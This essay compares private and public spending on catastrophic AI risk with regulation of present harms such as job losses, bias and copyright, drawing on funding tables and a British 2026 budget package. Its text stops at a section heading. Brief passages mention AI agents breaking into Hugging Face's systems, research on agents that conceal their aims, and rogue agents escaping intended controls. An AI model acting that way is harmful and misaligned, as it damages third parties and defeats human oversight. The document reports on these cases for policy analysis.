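# Spending on catastrophic AI risk compared with regulation of AI's present harms, and the reasons given for the difference

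## What is being compared, and how the dispute began

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which dangers should be funded and regulated first. Some worry most about disasters that have not happened yet, such as an AI system escaping human control or helping a terrorist build a biological weapon. Others worry most about harms that workers, artists and loan applicants already report. In recent years charitable foundations, AI developers and some governments have put growing sums into research on the possible disasters, while legislators have often postponed rules on job losses and on the use of copyrighted work, or left both to the courts. Critics say these priorities are misplaced. Some of the people they criticise deny that there is an imbalance, and whether one exists depends on who is paying, which country is considered and what is counted.

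### The terms

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual example is an AI system at least as capable as people that achieves its assigned goal in a way its builders didn't intend, with disastrous consequences for everyone. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, identifies this "control problem" as the main concern of the scientists who have warned about AI. However, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that AI ethics researchers also call a risk existential when it threatens one person or one community. In arguments about funding, the first sense is nearly always the relevant one.

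Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harms, including existential ones. If an attacker used an AI model to design a pathogen that killed a million people, that would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity would survive. A catastrophe also doesn't require a highly intelligent system. A group of AI researchers argued in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that accidents with systems such as autonomous nuclear weapons are more likely to come from flawed and rather stupid AI than from superintelligent AI.

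A near-term harm is one that is already occurring or that people expect within a few years. For example, a lender's software marks an applicant down because of her postcode, and she does not get the loan. Bristow and colleagues object to the phrase because bias will be around for the foreseeable future. They add that "near term" can make people who care about bias sound short-sighted, just as "long term" flatters those who worry about loss of control, which might itself do serious damage within a decade. The label is therefore best read as describing only when a harm begins, not how long it lasts or how much it matters.

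Some kinds of harm belong in both groups. Criminal use of AI ranges from writing a convincing fraudulent email to a hospital clerk, which is a near-term harm, to getting similar help to shut down a national power grid, which is a catastrophe. Job displacement means the loss of jobs, hours or entry-level openings because AI does the work. It is a present problem when a publisher stops hiring junior illustrators, but it could bring down governments if most paid work disappeared within a few years.

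Present harms could also lead to catastrophe more slowly. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that extreme positions drive too many debates about AI. But they also sketch a path to civilisational collapse that starts with ordinary abuses, in which human rights violations erode democracy, the weakened democracies fail to coordinate, and the world is left unable to deal with existential threats.

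Some spending is hard to classify. In *Time* in 2023, Jan Brauner and Alan Chan recommended independent audits of AI developers because auditors had already exposed bias in facial recognition and might one day catch a system subverting human control. A foundation that pays for such audits could count the grant as spending on either present harms or catastrophic risk.

### Why the comparison is not like for like

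Research spending can be looked up in the accounts of the governments, foundations and companies that fund it. Regulation has no comparable figure. If a parliament required AI developers to license every book they train on, the treasury would pay only to draft the law and perhaps to run a small complaints office. Developers would pay authors and publishers every year, possibly a great deal. Another government could spend heavily on safety research and require nothing of companies. Someone who judged priorities by public spending alone would conclude that the first government neglected copyright, despite its strict law, and that the second had AI under control.

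The usual complaint also compares research on catastrophic risk with regulation of present harms. But universities also study discrimination by algorithms, and legislators can write binding rules about catastrophic risk. A fair comparison would look at research on both kinds of harm, and separately at the laws covering each.

Four measures, read together, avoid most of the trouble:

- Money spent, which covers grants, companies' own research budgets and public appropriations. It suits research and is nearly useless for law. Funders also draw the boundary of "AI safety" differently, so totals from different sources rarely match.
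- Laws in force. The date that matters is the one from which a law binds somebody, because legislatures can pass an act and then put off its application. A count of AI laws also misses older statutes on discrimination, privacy or employment that apply to a decision whether a person or a program made it.
- Staff and legal powers. An institute with many scientists that has to ask developers for access to their models is in a different position from a small office that can demand documents and impose fines.
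- Political attention: summits, hearings, speeches, the subjects on which ministers ask for advice. Politicians can give it cheaply, and it is the hardest of the four to measure.

The quarrel started over attention, and people turned it into a claim about money fairly quickly.

### The letters of 2023 and the Bletchley summit

Before 2023, much of the policy discussion of AI concerned automated decisions that discriminate against people or invade their privacy. Joy Buolamwini, for example, told the science committee of the US House of Representatives about jobseekers who send their CVs to employers that use screening software without disclosing it, and said researchers had already shown automated decision systems to be biased. Other researchers in those years worried about human extinction. Bristow and colleagues trace the tension between the groups back well before 2023, but few people outside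 the field had reason to notice it then.

That changed in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the newest model from the American developer OpenAI, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not, governments should impose a moratorium. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed early on (Goudarzi, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2023), and the total later passed 31,000.

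The replies were quick. Timnit Gebru and others who wrote a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models responded on 31 March through DAIR (2023), the Distributed AI Research Institute. The letter had cited their paper in its support. They wrote that the letter addressed none of AI's ongoing harms, including the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted regulation that would force companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products put out. Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the 2021 paper, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

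"None" is too strong a description of the letter. Its signatories asked about losing control of civilisation and about whether we should "automate away all the jobs" in the same paragraph. They called for new regulators, liability for harm that AI causes, watermarks to expose synthetic media (which DAIR's authors said they agreed with), and public money for technical safety research. They left out copyright and the treatment of workers in the AI industry. The critics had a stronger case on those omissions, and in saying that the language of "powerful digital minds" drew most of the attention.

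A much shorter statement appeared on 30 May. Its single sentence called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included eminent academics and the heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Goudarzi counted more than 350 signatories. Executives of Meta did not sign. The statement did not ask for a budget or a law. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that they hoped to open up discussion. The Center for AI Safety added in the press release that the world must also deal with the harms people already feel.

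In June the editors of *Nature* urged everyone to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI posed risks today. Price replied that responsible regulation has to deal with both kinds of risk, and that concentrating on either alone would handicap the effort. He conceded that time and money are finite and that someone has to choose how to use them, but argued that a coordinated approach wastes less of both. That is plausible for work such as auditing, but less obviously so for a grant to study superintelligence.

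The British government then took up the subject and invited other states to a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023) gave the purpose as identifying next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models of the time. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023).

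The declaration mentions both kinds of harm but treats them differently. Fairness, bias, privacy and data protection come first. The governments called these issues "critically important", affirmed the urgency of addressing them, and welcomed the work under way in existing international forums. They then turned to frontier models and the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The agenda they set at the end concerns only the risks of frontier AI. It consists of building a shared scientific understanding of those risks and national policies to match. This can be read either as a sensible division of labour, with the new forum taking the new problem, or as a polite way of postponing action on discrimination.

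The British government also used the occasion to launch what it described to the UK Parliament as the world's first AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests models and does research. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025.

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individual experts, including Amnesty International and the main trade union confederations of Britain and the United States, wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Cantwell-Corn (2023) published extracts from the letter in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*. The signatories called the summit a closed-door event preoccupied with the remote risks of AI systems, and said the makers of those systems now wanted to shape the rules. For millions of people, they wrote, the harm meant "being fired from your job by algorithm" or being unfairly profiled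 for a loan, and small businesses and artists were being squeezed out too. They objected to the summit's agenda and guest list, but did not allege that money had moved from present harms to remote risks.

### The two research communities and the claim about resources

Other critics did allege it. Bristow and colleagues want to dissuade people from seeing the field as two hostile camps, and they begin by describing how each camp sees the other. They call the camps Ethics and Alignment and stress that both are caricatures.

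In this caricature, the ethics camp grew out of research on algorithmic bias and the social study of science. Its members attribute AI's harms to human prejudice and inequality, and they hold developers responsible for what they build. The alignment camp has roots in the mathematics of control. Its members care mainly about extinction and regard the problem as technical. Many of them have ties to effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with available resources, and to longtermism. The definition of longtermism is itself disputed. Bristow and colleagues loosely define it as giving a person in the far future the same moral weight as a person alive today, whereas Loi and colleagues define it as the much stronger idea that far-future effects should dominate our decisions.

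Bristow and colleagues report that the Ethics camp fears that spending money and talent on existential risk diverts both from present harms. It sees the Alignment camp as better organised and more successful at recruiting students, placing sympathetic people in influential posts and getting governments to frame their policies in its terms. People who spent their careers exposing algorithmic harms struggled for funding, and some suffered professionally for raising the subject. The Alignment camp sometimes disputes that the imbalance exists. The account gives no figures for either position, so it is good evidence of what people believed in 2023 and 2024 but weak evidence of where the money went.

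Loi and colleagues go further and say that longtermist and effective altruist views "receive outsized resources". They cite grants by OpenAI, a large philanthropic total for safety research and a British-led international research fund. These sums are real, but they all fall on one side of the comparison. Showing that they are outsized requires the amount spent on the other side, or at least an argument about what the right amount would be.

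The two communities are furthest apart on that argument. Bristow and colleagues suggest that the conflict stems partly from how likely each side thinks it is that AI will get out of control. The Alignment community mostly expects that people will eventually be able to build agents they cannot control, while the Ethics community considers this negligible for the foreseeable future, if not impossible. For someone who holds the Ethics view, nearly any sum spent on rogue AI is too much, regardless of how much is spent on present harms. Someone who holds the Alignment view could accept that safety research gets more money than research on bias and still think safety research is badly underfunded. The communities also differ in their values. Alignment tends to count how many people an outcome affects, including future generations, while Ethics gives priority to those who already carry the heaviest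 burdens. Two people could therefore agree on every spending figure and still disagree about whether the spending is imbalanced.

The camps are also less distinct than the caricature suggests. Many people in both support the same policy proposals and doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) list Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, alongside Gebru among the critics who say that talk of existential risk distracts from current issues. His criticism fits poorly with the charge that the industry as a whole promotes such talk to escape regulation.

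The first question is whether catastrophic risk receives more money, law, staff and attention than near-term harm, and from whom. Participants in the dispute mostly took the answer for granted. If catastrophic risk does receive more in some places, the reasons might be the size of the danger, the way governments work or the interests of the companies. Another open question is whether work on one kind of harm takes money or attention away from the other, since one could receive more without reducing what the other gets.

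## What philanthropists and AI developers have paid for

People who complain of an imbalance have a fairly strong case about private donors. A small group of foundations gave more than half a billion dollars to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give about three times as much in 2026. Donors who care more about jobs, local communities and the arts have also announced large sums, but less in total and often over longer periods. OpenAI's foundation is a partial exception, since it has announced more money for economic disruption than for AI safety.

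### The funders of AI safety

The figures below, in millions of US dollars, come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the funding platform Manifund's guide for grant seekers, last updated on 1 November. The right-hand column summarizes Manifund's notes on the source of each 2026 figure.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own forecast |
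| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Its own upper limit, for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Its own target |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Grants recommended in its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its own forecast for its first round |
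| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication to Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Grants up to November, extrapolated |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 | Estimate from a pledge of €50 million over three to seven years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Grants up to November, extrapolated |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | Estimate from what its predecessor had left |
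| Sum of the rows | 566 | 1,852 | |

Neither total is exact. Some money appears in two rows because funders give to one another. For example, Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund gives partly through Manifund. This overlap probably makes little difference to the overall picture, as Manifund's compilers also think.

The quality of the estimates is a bigger problem. About $770 million of the 2026 total, or two-fifths, rests on targets, guesses and a funding round whose results have not been published. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, says it will give "up to" $100 million this year, but that limit also covers animal welfare and work on democracy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's row for 2025 is its whole budget, although about $5 million of it went to biosecurity and other causes. The estimates also omit the Future of Life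 Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter and made grants of $7 million in 2025. The figures are reliable for the rough size of the totals and the direction of change, but not much more.

Most of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 one. It gets most of its funds from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also supplies $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest round, and nearly all the rest comes from Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped to build Skype. Critics who say that philanthropy favours catastrophic risk are therefore largely describing the choices of one couple and the staff who advise them.

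Coefficient's own figures differ a little from Manifund's. Manifund reached $409 million for 2025 by adding the grants of two Coefficient funds, $324 million from one for AI and $85 million from one for global catastrophic risks in general, so its total includes some money for dangers other than AI. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million for "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. Coefficient says it is on track to commit more than $1 billion to AI in 2026, though Manifund describes that sum as money for catastrophic risks. Coefficient counts biosecurity separately, at $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026.

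The $1 billion commitment also includes grants that cover more than one year's spending. Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep control of AI systems, will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, will receive $68 million over three. The largest grant, $160 million, goes to Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). By mid-October, Coefficient's public database listed about $287 million of grants for 2026 from the two funds. The Redwood and Resolution grants and a smaller one for a mathematics institute, all missing from the database, add about $240 million. Outsiders can't yet check the rest of the $1 billion grant by grant.

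Coefficient could apparently spend faster if it had more people. One of its grantmakers wrote in spring 2026, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that a new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and that otherwise the money would usually sit in an account for another year. A commenter was puzzled because he could name five organisations able to absorb an extra $10 million each. The grantmaker answered that some organisations want to diversify their funders, some are waiting for a review, and some have good uses for money that still don't meet Coefficient's funding standard. The 2026 figures in the table reflect how quickly a few dozen people can approve grants, and would probably be higher if donors' willingness to pay were the only limit.

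AI safety is still only about half of what Coefficient does. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the organisation is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 and is a major funder of global health and animal welfare. It has separately committed $1 billion to GiveWell, which looks for cheap ways to save and improve lives (GiveWell, *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that the organisation looks for large problems with little existing support.

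Some of this "safety" money pays for work on near-term harms. Epoch AI is using part of its new grant for programmes on the economics of AI. The Future of Life Institute pays creators of videos and other media about AI and, Manifund reports, now prioritises the industry's "race-to-replace" as well as loss of control. The GTR fund, set up by a German investor, lists AI's gradual effects on human development alongside biological and nuclear weapons. These are small parts of the total, but they mean that $1.85 billion is an upper estimate of what these funders spend on catastrophic risk, even if every forecast comes true.

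### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, owns about a quarter of the company. OpenAI valued that stake at more than $180 billion in February 2026. Until recently the non-profit gave away very little. Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, reports that its grants came to $7.6 million in 2024.

In March 2026 Bret Taylor, chair of the OpenAI Foundation's board, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs and economic impact, community programmes and what he called AI resilience. This would include the first instalments of a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience, announced the previous October. Beaty points out that the Foundation set no time frame for the $25 billion. Taylor also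 did not say how the $25 billion would be split between AI resilience and medicine, so it is unclear from the announcement whether safety will get most of it or very little.

*Resilience in the age of AI*, by Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the AI resilience programme, describes four areas of work: engineered pandemics, attacks on critical computer systems, the safety of AI models, and AI's impact on young people. The first three mostly concern catastrophic risk. The fourth concerns a near-term harm that has already led to lawsuits against chatbot makers. Zaremba wrote in June 2026 that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants across the programme, but did not divide the sum between the areas. Manifund found that the Foundation had not published a list of recipients by 1 November.

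The Foundation runs its work on jobs separately, because of what Zaremba calls "the scale of the economic transition". In May it set aside an initial $250 million to study AI's effects on employment and the economy, according to La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna busca transformar* (2026). The $250 million in the table is a different sum. It is Manifund's estimate of the Foundation's AI safety grants for all of 2026, based on the $130 million and the Foundation's wider plans.

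The Foundation has announced nearly twice as much funding for work on economic disruption as for AI resilience. This counts against the view that people close to the AI industry will pay only for research on remote dangers. However, a grant to study job losses does not require employers or developers to do anything, so someone who wants binding rules could reasonably consider $250 million of research a poor substitute.

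The Foundation also supports community groups through its People-First AI Fund. The fund completed a first round of $50 million in 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026). In October it awarded another $50 million to 163 American non-profits, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists community services, arts organisations and local journalism as the priorities. The grants are meant to help organisations explore how AI could strengthen their work, although recipients may choose any tool or none. Artists and journalists are among the people who object most strongly to how developers use their work. A local newspaper that wins a grant gets useful money, but no licence fee for articles that a developer has already used for training.

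It is unclear how much of the money has reached recipients. A spokesperson told La Nación in October that the Foundation had distributed $855 million since March. But according to a late-September report in the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, cited by Manifund, the Foundation had paid nearly $200 million and approved grant agreements worth more than $750 million. Inside Philanthropy also noted that the Foundation counts agreements, not payments, towards its $1 billion goal. The spokesperson was probably counting agreements too.

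### Money for jobs, communities and the arts

Humanity AI is probably the largest foundation effort focused on near-term concerns. Ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Omidyar, launched it on 14 October 2025 with a commitment of $500 million over five years. They describe themselves in the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* as supporters of the arts, labour, democracy, education and security, and say they want people to have a stake in AI's future.

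The commitment averages $100 million a year, which is less than a fifth of what Manifund's funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and about a twentieth of what they expect to give in 2026. Much of the gap is due to one very large funder, Coefficient Giving. Without it, the 2025 safety total would have been $157 million, similar in scale to what ten of the best-known foundations in the United States were planning to spend each year.

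It is hard to say which grants count towards the $500 million, because the members make grants on their own as well as together, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI*. The MacArthur Foundation announced $10 million of its own grants as "aligned" with the initiative in *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*. A foundation that has funded journalism or workers' rights for decades will also have grants that touch on AI but aren't labelled as AI grants. Many safety funders, by contrast, exist to work on AI and describe nearly everything they do as AI work. Counting only grants labelled as AI will therefore tend to exaggerate the gap.

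Spending by unions and creators' groups is even harder to count. A union pays its negotiators and lawyers from members' dues whether they are working on AI or pensions, so even complete accounts would not show what it spends on AI. Authors have also received copyright settlements from developers, but these are compensation for past conduct and don't belong in a total of funding. A fair total for near-term harms would have to include unions, civil rights groups, arts funders and university departments, which Manifund's bulletin was never meant to cover.

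Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on the labour market. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives that figure and announces a new fund that could eventually be far larger than everything described so far.

These sums allow a rough test of the gap, deliberately generous to the near-term side. Suppose the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic spent their entire $250 million and $200 million in 2026, which is unlikely, and Humanity AI spent a fifth of its pledge. With the OpenAI Foundation's latest $50 million for communities, the total would be

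$250m + $200m + $100m + $50m = $600m,

or about a third of the $1.85 billion that funders expect to give to AI safety. Omitted spending by unions and other groups would raise the share. Slower spending would lower it, and so would leaving out grants that mainly help organisations to use AI. On this evidence private donors do give more to catastrophic risk, probably several times more, but the ratio is too uncertain to state with any precision.

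Anthropic's new fund might change this. If stockholders approve, Anthropic will commit 5% of its shares to the fund, and its board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic's one worked example of how the fund might spend its money is help with labour market disruption, possibly through payments to particular groups of people. La Nación calculates that the first 5% would be worth $100 billion if Anthropic went public at a valuation of $2 trillion, as some analysts expect. A tenth of that would be $10 billion, more than the roughly $7 billion that Coefficient and its predecessors have given to all causes since 2011.

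The fund is only part of a larger expected increase in giving. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, and with a scheme that matches employees' donations, roughly 20% of the company's shares will go to public purposes, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Smith cites an estimate that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion of new philanthropic assets. Berger told him that this could mean roughly $40 billion of giving a year, if the donors spent a tenth of their assets annually. No one knows how they would divide it between safety, workers and malaria, and Berger said much the same about how large Coefficient might become. A growing part of the money on both sides will probably come from people who own shares in AI developers. Some safety funders already limit their financial ties to these companies.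 Astralis takes no money from the major AI companies or their employees, and Coefficient by default gives away any stakes it acquires in AI companies so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports.

These donors are also limited in what they can do about jobs. Sam Manning, who studies AI's economic effects at the research centre GovAI, told La Nación that public policy is the main tool and that philanthropic money alone isn't enough. He added that displaced workers may lose an identity as well as an income. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubted that people want to be automated out of work and then compensated. Donors can fund a safety test or an alignment experiment outright, but only legislators can pass a law on redundancy pay, so we should expect private money to lean towards research even among people who worry about both catastrophic risk and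 job losses.

### What developers spend on safety themselves

AI developers employ their own safety researchers, and they may well spend more on them than all the outside funders together. It is difficult to check. Zaremba writes that AI companies are "investing substantial resources in model safety" and gives no figure. Anthropic says that it keeps its safety and interpretability research inside the company because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. (Interpretability research tries to work out what is going on inside a model.)

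That explanation also shows why a published budget would be less informative than one might hope. Suppose an engineer trains a model to refuse requests for help with a bioweapon, and uses the same method to train it to follow a customer's formatting instructions. One company might count her whole salary as safety spending and another might count none of it, and both could defend the choice. Without a common rule, a developer might declare the largest safety budget only because it used the broadest definition.

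OpenAI made the best-known promise of a measurable amount. In July 2023 the company said that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Computing power is a sensible thing to promise because researchers need it for experiments and every product team wants it too. OpenAI gave the work to a new "superalignment" team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike.

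Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his group had at times struggled for computing power. *Fortune* reported the same month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. On the available accounts, OpenAI did not keep this unusually specific promise. Its safety research did continue, because other people at the company also worked on safety.

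The promise also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not what it bought later. If a company's computing power grew tenfold over the period, a fifth of the original amount would be 2% of the new total.

Developers have pooled a small amount of money for outside researchers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers founded, set up an AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million in October 2023. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reported more than $5 million for 11 projects, on subjects such as AI agents that conceal their aims and the detection of biological threats. Manifund found no new grantees in 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia committed computing power that it values at $250 million, over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Nvidia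 sells the hardware that provides such computing power, so the commitment may cost it much less than that.

Philanthropists sometimes pay for work that directly benefits developers. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research and one other outside organisation to analyse the breach. Berger told Smith that this kind of organisation "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". This is arguably healthy, since an investigator who relies on the developer for money has a reason to be gentle. But it also means that a donor is paying part of the cost of keeping a commercial product safe, so some of the $1.85 billion might be money that the industry would otherwise have to spend.

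### Safety funding beside capital spending

The sums look different when set against what the technology industry is building. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. This is money for long-lived assets, above all data centres and the chips inside them, and it was up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. Dividing the expected safety funding by the planned capital spending gives

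$1.852 billion ÷ $725 billion ≈ 0.0026,

which is about 0.26%, or one dollar for every $390. The four companies would get through the whole year's safety philanthropy in a little over 22 hours. In 2025 the equivalent share was $566 million ÷ $410 billion, or about 0.14%, so safety funding has grown faster than capital spending, from a very low base. Humanity AI's average of $100 million a year comes to 0.014% of the 2026 figure, or one dollar for every $7,250.

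People who want more safety research like this kind of comparison. It shows that outside funders spend very little compared with the industry they hope to influence, but it is a weaker guide to how much they should spend. The four companies also use their data centres for search, shopping and ordinary business computing. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the four, although they rent much of their computing power from them. Building something also nearly always costs far more than checking it. A city that spends $400 million on a bridge and $1 million on inspecting it may be spending too little on inspection, but we can't tell from the ratio without knowing what inspectors would find with another $1 million.

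The calculation leaves out the developers' own spending, which could change the result considerably. If the four companies spent the equivalent of 1% of their capital budgets on safety, that would be $7.25 billion, nearly four times the total from outside funders. If they spent a tenth of that, $725 million, they would be spending far less than outside funders.

Whether safety funding is outsized, as Loi and colleagues maintain, therefore depends partly on what it is compared with. It is large compared with private money for workers and artists, which is the comparison its critics have mostly made. Its defenders prefer to compare it with the cost of building the systems that safety researchers study, and next to that cost it is almost negligible.

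## What governments have paid for and which rules they have made

Britain spends heavily on catastrophic AI risk but has no statute that binds developers of frontier models. The European Union and several American states have passed rules for those developers, and also rules on deepfakes and discrimination. The American federal government has spent little on catastrophic risk, and its most important law on AI harms concerns intimate images.

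### The British package of October 2026

The British Treasury announced a set of AI measures on 24 October 2026, four days before the chancellor, John Healey, presented his first Budget. The Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four programmes under the heading of AI security. The Treasury also promised more money for an AI Economics Institute, which will study how AI affects productivity, growth, jobs and living standards. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reports that Healey added two more security programmes in the Budget itself.

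| Programme | £ million | Period stated | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | None | Detecting biological threats, developing vaccines and treatments |
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | 120 | None | Testing models, research, technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | None | Finding weak points in infrastructure and the economy |
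| National Cyber Shield | 60 | None | Using AI agents for cyber defence |
| **Security, as announced on 24 October** | **415** | | |
| National Agentic Security Unit | 40 | None | Detecting and responding to rogue AI agents |
| Cyber security in public services | 24 | None | Protecting hospitals, schools and councils |
| **Security, after the Budget** | **479** | | |
| AI Economics Institute | 23 | Three years | Research on AI's economic effects |

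EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) gives the same total for the first four lines. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) cites £154 million for cyber defences from the Budget, which equals the two cyber programmes plus the £24 million for public services. After the Budget, the industry body techUK also listed the original four lines and the £23 million in *Budget Bytes* (2026). At $1.34 to the pound, £415 million is about $556 million, almost the same as Manifund's total for private AI safety funding in 2025.

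The £415 million for security is 18 times the £23 million for the Economics Institute, but the yearly ratio depends on how long the security money has to last. The Institute will get a little under £8 million a year for three years. If the security programmes also run for three years, the yearly ratio is 18 to one. If the government spends all £415 million in one year, the ratio for that year is 54 to one, and if the money lasts ten years, the ratio is about five to one.

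The smaller figure is also in some doubt. The Treasury promised £10 million per year for work on how AI will reshape jobs and industry, but did not explain how this relates to the £23 million. The £10 million could be the Institute's whole yearly budget, including money it already had. If it is a separate sum, the three-year total for economic research is £53 million, and the ratio for equal periods falls to about eight to one. The UK government has also set up a Future of Work Unit to collect evidence on the labour market, according to its *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. The Budget included support for workers adapting to new technology, but CNA's *UK's Healey offers grid access incentives for critical data centres* gives no amount.

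Much of the rest of the package is meant to get more AI built and used, not to address either kind of harm. techUK puts the total at more than £700 million, including £140 million to invest in British AI companies and buy their research. That is six times the new money for the Economics Institute. Another £60 million is for an AI Pathfinder Fund that will support work across government.

Even on security, ministers have committed money before writing rules. Koopman reports that they will consult next year on who should be liable for cyber breaches and how to deal with insecure technology at its source. A hospital may get help to defend its computers well before anyone decides whether the company that sold it insecure software should pay for the damage from an attack.

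### How much of the money is for existential risk

On a narrow reading, existential-risk work means work on keeping very capable AI systems under human control. In the original package, only AISI's £120 million could plausibly pay for much of that:

£120m ÷ £415m ≈ 29%.

This is an upper limit because AISI also tests whether models can help people hack computers, commit crimes or make weapons, and the Treasury has not divided the new money between these subjects. Including the new National Agentic Security Unit raises the limit to £160 million of £479 million, or 33%. But the unit's job is to detect and respond to AI agents operating outside their intended controls, and such agents can be a serious nuisance without threatening humanity. One of AISI's clearest commitments to existential risk is the Alignment Project, an international research fund it launched in July 2025 with £15 million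 from several partners.

A broad reading would add engineered pandemics, since people who worry about extinction often put them near the top of the list. Counting the whole biosecurity initiative gives

(£120m + £165m) ÷ £415m ≈ 69%.

Some of this money is simply public health spending that makes use of AI. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the new lab will deal with a wide range of biological risks, "including those enabled by advances in AI". Its first tasks are to detect threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, which would be just as useful in an ordinary influenza pandemic. The other £65 million is for tracking dangerous pathogens and developing countermeasures, and the Animal and Plant Health Agency is one of the partners in the wider initiative.

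The lab's £100 million of public money comes with up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, provided as computing and model credits, access to models and technical support. This contribution is not public spending, and the lab cannot use it for salaries as it could use cash.

The remaining £130 million is for cyber defence. It could help prevent a catastrophe such as the loss of the electricity grid, but is unlikely to prevent human extinction. It could also stop the kind of attack that already closes hospital departments for a week. Counting the two cyber programmes as work on near-term harms would bring the near-term total to £153 million, including the Economics Institute, against £285 million for AISI and biosecurity. This reclassification alone would shrink the gap from 18 to one to less than two to one.

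That reclassification is rather generous to the government, because workers and artists who complain of neglect are rarely asking for better defences against hackers. By the package's figures, ministers gave far more to security than to studying job losses, but the figures don't support the stronger claim that ministers put £415 million into preventing human extinction.

### AISI's money and its narrower remit

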